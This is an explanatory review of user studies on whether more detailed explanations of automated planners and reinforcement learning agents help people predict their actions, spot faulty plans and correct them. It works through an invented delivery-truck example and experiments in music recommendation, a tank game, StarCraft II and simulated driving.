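# How the level of detail in plan explanations affects people's ability to predict and correct automated planners: the evidence from user studies

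## Plans, explanations and levels of detail

An automated planner is a program that works out which actions will lead from a given situation to a goal. Planners route delivery vehicles, schedule satellite observations and direct rovers. People who have to approve a plan, or work next to the machine that carries it out, usually want an explanation of what the machine will do and why. That explanation can be one sentence or several pages long. User studies test whether more detail helps people predict the next action, notice that a plan is wrong, and correct it.

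### What a planner works with

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use the standard form of a planning problem. It starts from a stock of facts, each true or false at any moment ("the parcel is in the truck"). A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The planner begins in an initial state, and the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In symbols, an action $a$ can run in a state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is

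$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ the facts that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one. Actions can also have costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan is cheaper.

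Some agents follow a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a mapping from every state to the action the agent should take there. Reinforcement learning agents learn policies by trial and error from numerical rewards. A nine-step plan fits on a page, but a policy for a game may cover millions of states, so any description that a person can read includes only some of them.

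Chakraborti and colleagues describe an explanation as an answer to "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", which succeeds if the person can then check the answer for themselves. One branch of the field treats explaining as correcting a person's mistaken model of the task. Experimenters tend to use "explanation" more loosely, for any text or picture that shows what an agent will do or why.

### One delivery plan, described three times

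Take an invented case. A depot has one driver, a truck that weighs 12 tonnes and a van that weighs 3. The driver must bring a pallet of tiles to a builder's yard on the near bank of a river and a box of medicine to a clinic on the far bank. The pallet does not fit in the van. The only bridge carries 7.5 tonnes. The planner's data include all these figures, but the engineer who wrote the action "cross the bridge" forgot the precondition that compares the vehicle's weight with the limit. (A bridge with a weight limit also appears in a delivery task that Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, gave to their participants.) The planner duly sends the truck across. Three descriptions of its plan might read:

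- **Terse.** The truck will deliver the tiles and the medicine.
- **Abstract.** The truck will take both loads from the depot, drop the tiles at the yard, cross the river and drop the medicine at the clinic.
- **Full.** (1) The driver boards the truck (12 tonnes, diesel) at the depot. (2) The driver loads the tiles. (3) The driver loads the medicine. (4) The truck goes to the yard, 12 minutes. (5) The driver unloads the tiles. (6) The truck goes to the bridge, 6 minutes. (7) The truck crosses the bridge (80 metres, limit 7.5 tonnes, no toll). (8) The truck goes to the clinic, 9 minutes. (9) The driver unloads the medicine.

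The terse version gives a reader almost nothing to check. The abstract version mentions the crossing but no weights, and the plan it describes would work if bridges could carry any load. The full version includes both of the numbers needed to find the faulty step, but they are six steps apart and appear beside an irrelevant fuel type and toll. The other eight steps are fine.

Planning researchers give "abstraction" an exact meaning, and it accounts for what goes wrong in the middle version. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, build an abstract problem by deleting chosen facts from the original one. Every plan that solved the original problem then has a counterpart that solves the abstract problem. The abstract problem can have further solutions too, because deleting a precondition removes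 an obstacle:

$$\text{Solutions}(\text{original}) \subseteq \text{Solutions}(\text{abstract}).$$

The truck's route is one of those further solutions. It solves the delivery problem without weights but fails the real one. Any plan that fails in the abstract problem will certainly fail in the real one, but passing the abstract check doesn't guarantee that a plan is possible. Someone who studies the abstract description carefully and reasons correctly will therefore still approve the truck's route.

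Sreedharan and colleagues propose an algorithm that puts back only the missing facts that matter to a person's question. In their example, an operator asks why a rover on Mars returns to base before it heads for a vantage point. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of missing facts that rules out the direct route, and finds the battery level. The researchers warn that other details might overwhelm and confuse the person. But the method assumes that the robot's model is correct and that the person's model is a simplified copy of it. At the depot, the planner's model is the faulty one. The weights have no bearing in that model on whether the plan works, so software that selects relevant facts from it would leave the weights out.

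Relevance also depends on the set of cases being considered, which is how Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) define it in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. If all the flowers in the set have spiky leaves, a rule for telling scented flowers from unscented ones can leave out the spikes (removal). If watery and muddy habitats lead to the same conclusion, the rule can merge them into "water or mud" (clustering). Participants read two explained examples from a domain and then classified six new ones without help. Clustering improved their accuracy, and removal shortened their answer times. This is good evidence for abstraction in its safest form, where the lost details could not have changed the right answer. A bridge limit is similarly irrelevant while a depot owns only vans, but it becomes relevant if the depot buys a truck.

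### Four things called detail

The three delivery descriptions differ in several respects at once, and so do the explanations in many experiments. The simplest difference is length, the number of words or steps. Another is abstraction, which concerns the facts and distinctions a description keeps. Abstraction can vary while length stays the same ("crosses the river" against "crosses the 7.5-tonne bridge"). *Verbalization* (2016), a paper on mobile robots that narrate their routes, treats length and abstraction separately. It describes a space of possible narrations that vary in vocabulary, from distances and speeds to hallways and landmarks, in number of words, and in whether they cover the whole route or only part of it.

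Completeness is the share of the plan, or of the system behind it, that the explanation covers. An explanation can describe the first three steps of a plan at length and in concrete terms but omit the other six. A designer can also add new kinds of information, such as a reason (the truck goes because the pallet does not fit in the van), a degree of confidence, or a predicted arrival time. Control-room researchers add this information in stages, which they call transparency levels.

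The term "level of detail" covers all of these, so when one experiment finds that more detail helps and another finds that it does not, the first may have added reasons and the second steps.

### From explanation to correction

Designers who add an explanation usually assume that it will give the person a better mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. They expect this to help the person predict what the system will do, notice when it is about to do something wrong, and correct it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) explicitly presents a similar idea as a hypothesis: good explanations lead to good mental models, which lead to good performance and appropriate trust.

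Experimenters test the chain at different points, with three families of measure.

| Measure | What the participant does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | States the next action before seeing it | "The truck has left the yard. Where will it go next?" |
| Error finding | Judges a plan or agent whose faults the experimenter knows | "Can the driver carry out this plan? If not, which step fails?" |
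| Self-report | Rates their own understanding, trust, effort or preference | "Did this explanation have enough detail?" |

A participant who has read the abstract delivery plan would get the first question right and the second wrong, and could sincerely answer yes to the third.

The first step can fail because people read things into an explanation that it does not contain. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that explanations should anticipate this kind of misreading. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave people a complete list of the information that a music recommender used. Every participant still assumed at some point that the program had information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

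A good mental model does not always lead to good predictions either. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people drew adequate diagrams of a system but predicted its behavior no better, and in which operators ran a simulated factory well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend testing people's understanding in more than one way.

People who can predict a planner's next move may still miss its errors. To predict the truck's next move, a person needs to know what the planner will do, but to see that the move is wrong, they also need to know what bridges can bear and think of it at the right moment. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and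 model predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Yet people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially vanished when a line of text flagged those apartments as unusual, which suggests that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment itself. The study tested price estimates rather than plans, but the full delivery description carries the same risk. Flagging step 7 would probably help more than adding three further steps, provided that someone knows which step to flag.

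Correcting a plan requires still more information. A supervisor who notices that the truck is overweight cannot simply switch to the van, because the pallet does not fit in it. Instead, the supervisor must schedule two trips, sending the tiles by truck and then the medicine by van.

Trust is the last effect in the chain, and studies can easily measure the wrong thing. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) treats trust mainly as an attitude that people report, though their use of a system gives indirect evidence of it. Designers want calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust across the board makes people more willing to accept bad plans as well as good ones. Satisfaction doesn't show that an explanation worked either, since people can be satisfied with a misleading account that matches what they want to hear, as Sreedharan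 and colleagues point out in their book. Ratings can also change once people have to use what they think they know. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings fell after they took a test of their mental model.

### More, or just enough

Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who have studied how to explain software to people without technical training, borrowed two terms from logic in their 2013 music study. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). The abstract delivery description is sound but incomplete. It would be unsound if it added that the planner chose the truck for its speed when the real reason was the size of the pallet. An explanation can be sound and complete even if the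 plan it describes is bad.

Seventeen people listened to songs that the recommender had picked and read explanations of its choices on paper. The explanations came in four versions: high on both soundness and completeness, medium on both, high only on soundness, and high only on completeness. The fullest version produced three of the four best mental-model scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The team had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to be the "sweet spot". People given the version high only on soundness also scored badly. Those with the most faithful account of each song choice studied it closely and looked at the overview of the whole system only about half as often as those with the simplest account. The version high only on completeness gave people fairly good mental models but produced the three lowest trust scores.

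Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The medium version and the sound-but-incomplete version, which produced the poorest mental models, were also the two without a flow chart of how the recommender worked. The flow chart may have mattered more than the overall amount of information.

Two years later the advice had become three principles: "Be Sound", "Be Complete" and "But Don't Overwhelm". Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built them into a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. They dealt with the conflict between being complete and not overwhelming people by simplifying the program as well as its explanation. By default it used only ten words to tell the topics apart, which was few enough to show in full, and tests had shown no gain from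 using up to fifty. Designers of planners can seldom simplify in this way, because a bridge limit is a real constraint that the planner has to take into account.

In the experiment, 40 people used this program and 37 used a version without explanations. The first group averaged 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, 52 percent higher than the second group's 10.4, and the questionnaires gave no evidence of a heavier workload. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the explanations, because the first group could also adjust individual words, which the second could not, and had a sheet of important words in front of them during the test. They averaged 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, the one component the sheet did not reveal, although the program had explained it on screen. People with better mental models tended to have better-sorted messages, but the correlation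 was only 0.28, and part of it may reflect the extra controls because it was calculated across both groups together.

Work from the same research group thus supports both "more is better" and "there is an optimum". In a six-person pilot for *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering software agents, one user trusted the plan but also found the stream of low-level steps overwhelming. For the depot, "more is better" implies that more people will stop the truck at each move from terse to abstract to full, while "there is an optimum" implies that some middle version will beat both extremes. An experiment that compares only two levels cannot distinguish these views, because both are consistent with a rise from the lower level to the higher. The best level may also depend on the question. The abstract description is probably the quickest way to learn where the truck will go next, but it does not help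 people discover that the truck should not go there.

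## Predicting a learning agent's moves in a strategy game

Strategy games suit tests of forward prediction because the agent makes many decisions, and experimenters can ask people to predict each one and then check the prediction against what the agent did. In StarCraft II, for example, players gather resources, construct buildings, produce units and send them to fight, all in real time. A reinforcement learning agent follows a policy that nobody has written down as rules, so people have to predict its next move from its past moves and any explanations its designers supply.

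### What people ask while they watch

Researchers at Oregon State University first studied what people want to know when they watch an agent play. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), 20 students who played StarCraft watched a 16-minute recording of a match in pairs and thought aloud. The researchers told them that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both players were human professionals. The students asked 202 questions, of which 148 were about what was happening or had happened, such as whether a player was building anything new. Only 21 were about why a player had or had not done something, and about half of those followed a surprise. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the proportions of question types are nearly the same without them.

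The students asked many of the "what" questions to keep up with the game. Professional players regularly make more than several hundred actions a minute, and the students missed events that mattered to them. One pair rewound so often that they took 61 minutes to watch the 16-minute recording. When Penney and colleagues asked which decisions in the recording were critical to the outcome, one pair listed 11 and another listed 65.

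Professional commentators concentrate on similar information. Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, analyzed what 16 of them said during ten tournament games. About 3 percent of their 1,024 explanations gave a reason why a player had or had not done something, while more than half described the player's actions or the state of the game. Reasons may have been rare because the audience knew the game well enough to expect most moves, or because the commentators lacked the time to go back to an earlier event while the game carried on. They often stated a general rule instead, such as which units a player needs against a certain threat. This conveys much of the reason in fewer words.

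Neither study measured whether any of this information improves predictions. Both also concern human players whose moves were mostly conventional, and viewers have little reason to ask about moves they expect. Learned policies can be less conventional, and *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* reports that even very experienced people had difficulty judging some of a real AI's unconventional behavior.

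### Four targets and fourteen decisions

The Oregon State group then built a much smaller game, in which nobody could overlook a decision. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first reported their experiment with it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), then gave a fuller account in a journal article, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

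The agent in this game controls a tank in the middle of a map. Each quadrant of the map contains one object, and at every decision point the agent must attack one of the four. It earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when its tank or allies take damage. Large forts have more health than small ones and do more damage. After the tank destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. When the tank is destroyed, the round ends and the score is final.

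The team recruited 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the 124, 78 percent had spent at least ten hours on games of this type. The team split the students into four groups of about 31, all of which saw the game and the score. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both maps and bars.

Everyone had a 20-minute tutorial and then went through the same 14 decision points. At each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and the explanation for their group. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help people predict later moves, and only if they learned something general from it. After the last decision, the students described in their own words how the agent worked.

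### How reward bars work

For each action $a$ available in a state $s$, the agent has learned a number $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the action with the highest number. A person who sees the numbers for two targets can tell which one the agent will attack and how far apart the numbers are, but not which expected rewards account for the difference.

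Reward decomposition splits the number by source. Anderson and colleagues sorted the game's rewards into six types: damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, and the same two for friendly forts and for towns and cities. The agent learned a separate estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type $c$, and the total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is choosing between a large enemy fort and an enemy tank that threatens a friendly city.

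| Expected future points from | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +70 | +40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +90 | +60 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −10 | −10 |
| Damage to towns and cities | −35 | −5 |
| Total | +115 | +85 |

The totals show only that the agent will attack the fort. The separate rows, which students saw as bars, also show that the agent predicts it will lose 30 more points through damage to the city but gain 60 more from enemy forts.

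The bars are the numbers that decide the move, so they are sound in the sense that Kulesza's group gave the word. This follows from how the agent learns. After each move in training, it adjusts every estimate by the same rule,

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\bigr].$$

Here $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the agent's next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the discount $\gamma$ on later rewards was 0.9. For example, if an estimate is 70, the agent gains 20 points of that type, and the corresponding estimate for its next action is 80, then the new estimate is $0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times (20 + 0.9 \times 80) = 72.2$. All six estimates use the same next action, so the six adjustments add up to the usual adjustment for the total.

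### How saliency maps work

A saliency map highlights the parts of a situation that most affect the agent's calculation. Software can find these parts by perturbation, which means changing one thing, running the calculation again and measuring the difference. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) did this for old video games by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If blurring the ball in Pong changes the agent's output a lot, the map highlights the area around the ball.

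Anderson and colleagues changed whole objects instead. Their software altered a fort's health by 30 percent, turned a friend into an enemy, a large object into a small one or a city into a fort, or removed a tank. The brightness of an object $u$ depends on

$$\Delta_u = \left| Q_c(s'_u, a) - Q_c(s, a) \right|,$$

where $s'_u$ is the situation after the change. If the estimate for destroying a fort falls from 90 to 50 when the fort's health changes, the difference is 40 and the fort appears bright on the health map. If changing its size moves the estimate only to 88, the fort is nearly dark on the size map.

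The formula takes the absolute value, so it loses the direction of the effect. A bright fort on the health map shows that health matters, but not whether the agent prefers strong or weak targets. People tend to fill such gaps themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the brick wall. The tunnel was bright on the original map, but when they mirrored the wall, the brightness did not move to the new tunnel as it should have. Students with a 20-minute tutorial are unlikely to read these maps more carefully than the researchers who made the claims.

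### Better descriptions of the agent

Students who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = .005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100, which is fairly large given that scores within each group were typically spread about 31 points around the average. Reward bars seem to have contributed more than saliency maps. People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored better than people who did not (p = .012), while the same comparison for maps was inconclusive (p = .086).

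The scoring may have favored students who saw reward bars, though. Anderson and colleagues gave 25 points for each of four ideas, which were that the agent acts consistently, that it maximizes its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Graders added small bonuses for subtler observations and took off points for mistakes. The tutorial introduced reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so a student who had looked at them 14 times was likely to write about scores. Saying that the agent assigns scores and decides by them was enough for credit. Students without the bars might have thought it too obvious to mention that a game-playing program tries to get points.

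Consistent with this suspicion, 36 of the 46 people who mentioned maximizing the score had seen reward bars. Mentioning it earned 25 points, so that difference alone puts the people with bars about 10 points ahead on average, which is probably most of their lead. Saliency maps also came with useful words. One map concerned friends and enemies, and under the grading scheme, graders were to look for roughly those words, as long as the student had stated a general rule.

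The result still has some value, because a person who learned from the bars that the agent maximizes its score learned something true. The scoring also put people with explanations at a disadvantage in one way, since only they could lose 5 points for misreading one. But an unknown part of the gap reflects what people thought to write down, and the experiment cannot separate that from what they understood.

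Better evidence for the bars comes from a flaw that the students had no familiar term for. During training, the agent sometimes moved at random to explore, and some of those moves hit its own allies, so the estimates it learned included the penalties for these accidents. After training, the random moves stopped and the agent attacked allies only when it had no other option, but its estimates still included large expected losses from harming them. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Eight people described it, and all eight were in the two groups that saw reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the probability of this would have been about 0.3%. The other 54 people with bars did not mention the flaw in their final descriptions of how the agent worked, which are the only answers counted here. Some may have mentioned it earlier, when they answered questions about the agent's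 misbehavior at every decision point, a task closer to structured fault-finding.

### No clear gain in predictions

Students in all four groups were no better at predicting the agent's moves late in the session than early on, although they saw the right answer after every attempt. Accuracy varied widely between decisions. At four of the 14 points, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could do little to improve accuracy. At points 10 and 12, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group beat the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got point 10 wrong.

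Reward bars did seem to help people predict one odd behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless the map had no other enemies, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. Most people expected it to save the city. An enemy tank appeared at three decision points, and at all three, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without. The list of reward types has no entry for enemy tanks, which may be why the agent neglected them and why people with the bars could anticipate this.

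At points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload, in line with Kulesza's warning not to overwhelm people. They quote two students on point 6. One, who had no explanations, correctly picked the enemy that seemed to have the least health. The other, who had both, considered the tank's own health, then friend or enemy status, then a preference for healthier enemies, and chose wrong. But the agent did tend to prefer healthier enemies, and students earned credit for stating this rule in the description task. The second student may therefore have applied a good general rule to an exception.

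The overload finding could also be due to chance. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would be expected to come last three or four times by luck alone, and the group with both explanations came last three times. The group without explanations came first at those same points, which is more striking, but chance would produce this combination three or more times in roughly one experiment out of ten. The researchers did not run a statistical test on these points. They argue that combining all the decisions would have cancelled out real differences between situations. That is plausible, but their claim that extra explanation made predictions worse still rests on a pattern they picked out afterwards. The experiment also provides no good evidence that extra explanation made predictions better overall.

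### What the extra detail cost

The costs are clearer. For each decision, the researchers estimated how long people with both explanations should take. They started from the time $T_0$ of the group without explanations and added the extra time that each explanation took when shown alone:

$$T_{\text{expected}} = T_0 + (T_{\text{maps}} - T_0) + (T_{\text{bars}} - T_0).$$

Adding the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars to the time for the bare game gives an estimate for the group with both explanations. In an invented example, if the bare game took three minutes, maps added one and bars added one and a half, the estimate would be five and a half minutes. The group took longer than its estimate at all 14 decisions. Students had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other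 three groups together, which is about five times their rate per decision.

Anderson and colleagues point out in the journal version that the group with both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, because the software drew a row for each bar, while the group with only saliency maps saw one row. The estimate therefore allows for too little reading, and some or all of the excess work may come from the additional maps rather than from combining explanations. The same imbalance affects the descriptions, since the group with both explanations had more maps to learn from as well as the bars.

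The journal version also includes answers to NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. People who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). Those who saw both also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of the two explanations would add up to, but the additional maps could also explain that.

The most useful addition is an analysis of how people arrived at their predictions. Some tried to guess what the next explanation would look like and inferred the move from that. For example, they predicted that the agent would attack the target they expected to have the tallest bars. People who saw only reward bars did this at 3.5 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for people who saw only maps. The group with only reward bars also referred less often to what was on the game map, at 9.1 decisions compared with 11.6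 for people who saw no explanation. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula seemed to pay less attention to the apartment. In the tank game, imagining the bars did not clearly make predictions more accurate, though two hours may be too short to learn to do it well.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

An experiment at the University of Melbourne did find that people made better predictions with explanations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained a StarCraft II agent's actions through a chain of causes. They drew a graph by hand showing which quantities in the game affect which others, and through which actions. For instance, building supply depots makes it possible to have more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software then learned the size of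 each effect from the agent's training games. As a check, the researchers had a computer predict the agent's actions from the resulting equations, and it was right about 95 percent of the time.

To explain an action, the software follows the chain from the action to the goal. It leaves out links in the middle, because a full chain through a large graph could overwhelm people. For a "why not" question, it compares two chains and mentions only what differs. If someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the answer is that it was better to build a supply depot to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

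The researchers recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30. One group saw the game without explanations. Another learned only which quantity an action was likely to increase. The third saw abstract causal explanations, and the fourth saw a detailed version whose graph also included the agent's elementary actions. Everyone watched five clips, and those with explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose the agent's next action from a short list. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

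| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant quantity only | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

People given the abstract causal version did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = .006) and those who learned only the relevant quantity (p = .034). The gain over no explanation was modest, a little more than one additional correct prediction in eight, but the group without explanations scored barely above the 8 points anyone could get by answering "I don't know" every time.

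The comparison between the two causal versions bears most directly on level of detail, and it is inconclusive. The abstract group was 0.7 points ahead (p = .735), but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.6-point advantage for the abstract version to a 1.1-point advantage for the detailed one. The experiment was too small to rank the two. The detailed group also did not differ significantly from the group without explanations (p = .097), but this does not show that the additional detail made the explanation worse. The results do suggest that the type of information mattered. People gained little from learning only which quantity an action would increase, and more when they also learned what that quantity was for.

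People's ratings of the explanations only partly match how well they predicted the agent's moves. They rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the explanations that named only a relevant quantity. But when asked how well the explanations helped them understand, they did not rate the causal version significantly higher than either the relevant-quantity version or no explanation, even though they predicted better with it. Trust didn't change significantly on any of the four scales. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust needs more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player, in which case an increase in trust would have been a bad result.

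Explanations helped people predict the agent's moves in the Melbourne StarCraft study but not clearly in the Oregon tank game study, and any of several differences between the tests could explain this. The StarCraft players chose from a short list of described actions, while the students in the tank game could pick any move available to the agent. The StarCraft explanations were sentences that linked an action to a goal, and people asked for the ones they wanted. The students had to interpret up to 24 bars under a time limit, and the group that got both bars and saliency maps had five maps for each bar. The Melbourne team also added up the scores from all eight predictions, which makes a small advantage easier to detect than comparing results decision by decision.

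Repeating one experiment with the other's test would help to settle this. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) came close to doing so. In that study, 30 people received causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent, simpler explanations or none, and then predicted its moves in eight rounds. But the researchers used the predictions only to get participants thinking, and analyzed the 240 explanations that the participants wrote. Some more recent experiments use other measures. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, asked how explainable people found agents' strategies at various levels of granularity. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated causal explanations of single game situations as more satisfying and more sufficient than one graph of the whole game. The Melbourne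 result is a reason not to substitute such ratings for predictions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a harder test, in which 70 people, about half of whom received explanations, had to work out what had caused an agent to fail.

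## Predicting what robots and other controllers will do

In the strategy-game experiments, groups with different explanations also received different information, so better predictions could have come from either what an explanation contained or how it was presented. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) kept the information the same by presenting one complete driving policy in four formats, and tested which format best helped people predict what a simulated self-driving car would do.

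### One driving policy in four formats

The car drives on a three-lane highway among other traffic. Its policy is a decision tree, a set of yes/no questions whose branches end in actions. Although the article concerns reinforcement learning, the researchers took this policy from 200 that people had specified for the car in earlier work. The tree has seven questions and eight endings, but it is only three levels deep, so a reader answers three questions to find the car's next action. In an invented example, if a slow car is ahead, the left lane is not free and the right lane is free, the car moves right.

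One group saw the tree. The other groups each saw a paragraph generated from it by a simple template (basic text), the same rules in plainer, indented language (modified text), or if-else statements like a computer program's. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) called the modified text an "abstraction" of the basic text in an earlier version of the article, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*. But they later described all four explanations as perfectly sound and complete, so the experiment varied format and wording, not how much of the policy people saw.

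The researchers recruited 231 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone watched a one-minute video of the car, followed by four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence. They then repeated the four tasks with an explanation on the page, so they could apply the rules directly to the clip. The students in the tank game, by contrast, saw each explanation only after making their prediction.

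The main measure combines accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}.$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and $b$ and $a$ mean before and after the explanation. If someone first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6, those answers add up to 0. If they then get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, their score is 2.0. But people can also raise their score by becoming more confident in answers they already had right, so the number of right answers is a better measure of how well they predict.

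On that measure, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text (p < .001), and 1.1 more than people with the basic text (p < .01). On the combined score, which can run from −8 to 8, people with the modified text scored 2.5 points lower than people with the tree and 1.4 points lower than people with the program. Yet people rated the modified text as more useful than either. They rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and the researchers report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

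### Computing experience and a crash

Of the 231 people, 46 reported any computer science experience, and they may account for much of the tree's advantage. The tree's lead over the modified text was 2.2 points smaller among people with little experience (p < .001). If the overall estimate of 2.5 points describes people with experience, as the size of the standard errors suggests, the lead for everyone else was about 0.4 points. By the same calculation, the program had no lead in this group. People rated their own experience, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence with technical material. A tree may therefore help the general public less than the overall estimate implies.

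Some participants' comments fit this pattern. One person said the program made them second-guess their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task. Someone who had the modified text wanted sentences about left and right merged. This was a complaint about length, and a shorter version could have stated the same rules.

The introductory video also ended differently for different people, with the car either reaching a finish line or crashing into another vehicle, although the same policy produced both videos. Those who saw the car finish had a more favorable attitude toward it (p < .05), but seeing the crash had no significant effect on prediction scores or on ratings of usefulness and ease of use. The researchers suspect that the crash affected trust as well, but their data did not meet the assumptions of the test. One possible answer in the prediction tasks was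 that the car would keep its speed and hit the car ahead. The published scores combine all four clips, so they do not show whether people who had seen a crash were better at predicting one.

### When prose helps

Both texts in the driving experiment were rules written out as sentences. It may be more useful for the text to state what an agent is trying to do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations with 29 university students, using a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer may clear rubble as soon as it appears or explore every room first, and the same move can fit either strategy.

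The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and extracted the branch that led to its current action. Some explanations stated that branch literally. For others, a language model turned the branch into a short account of the agent's likely aim. The students predicted the next move without an explanation and then again with one. Their odds of being right were about 4 times as high with the language model's account as with no explanation, equivalent to going from 50 to 80 percent, and about 18 times as high as with the literal version. These figures imply that the literal version was worse than no explanation. The difference between the language model's account and explanations by a human expert was not significant.

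The language model's account adds an inferred aim, so it differs from the literal branch in content as well as wording. Another comparison kept the format constant by having the same kind of model write explanations from a record of the agent's moves, without the tree. Separate checks found that these explanations were often based on a wrong assumption about the agent's strategy. The students' odds of predicting correctly were about 14 times higher with the explanations based on the tree, but the students did not significantly prefer those explanations. In interviews, some said that an explanation that did not fit this agent could still be valid for a different one.

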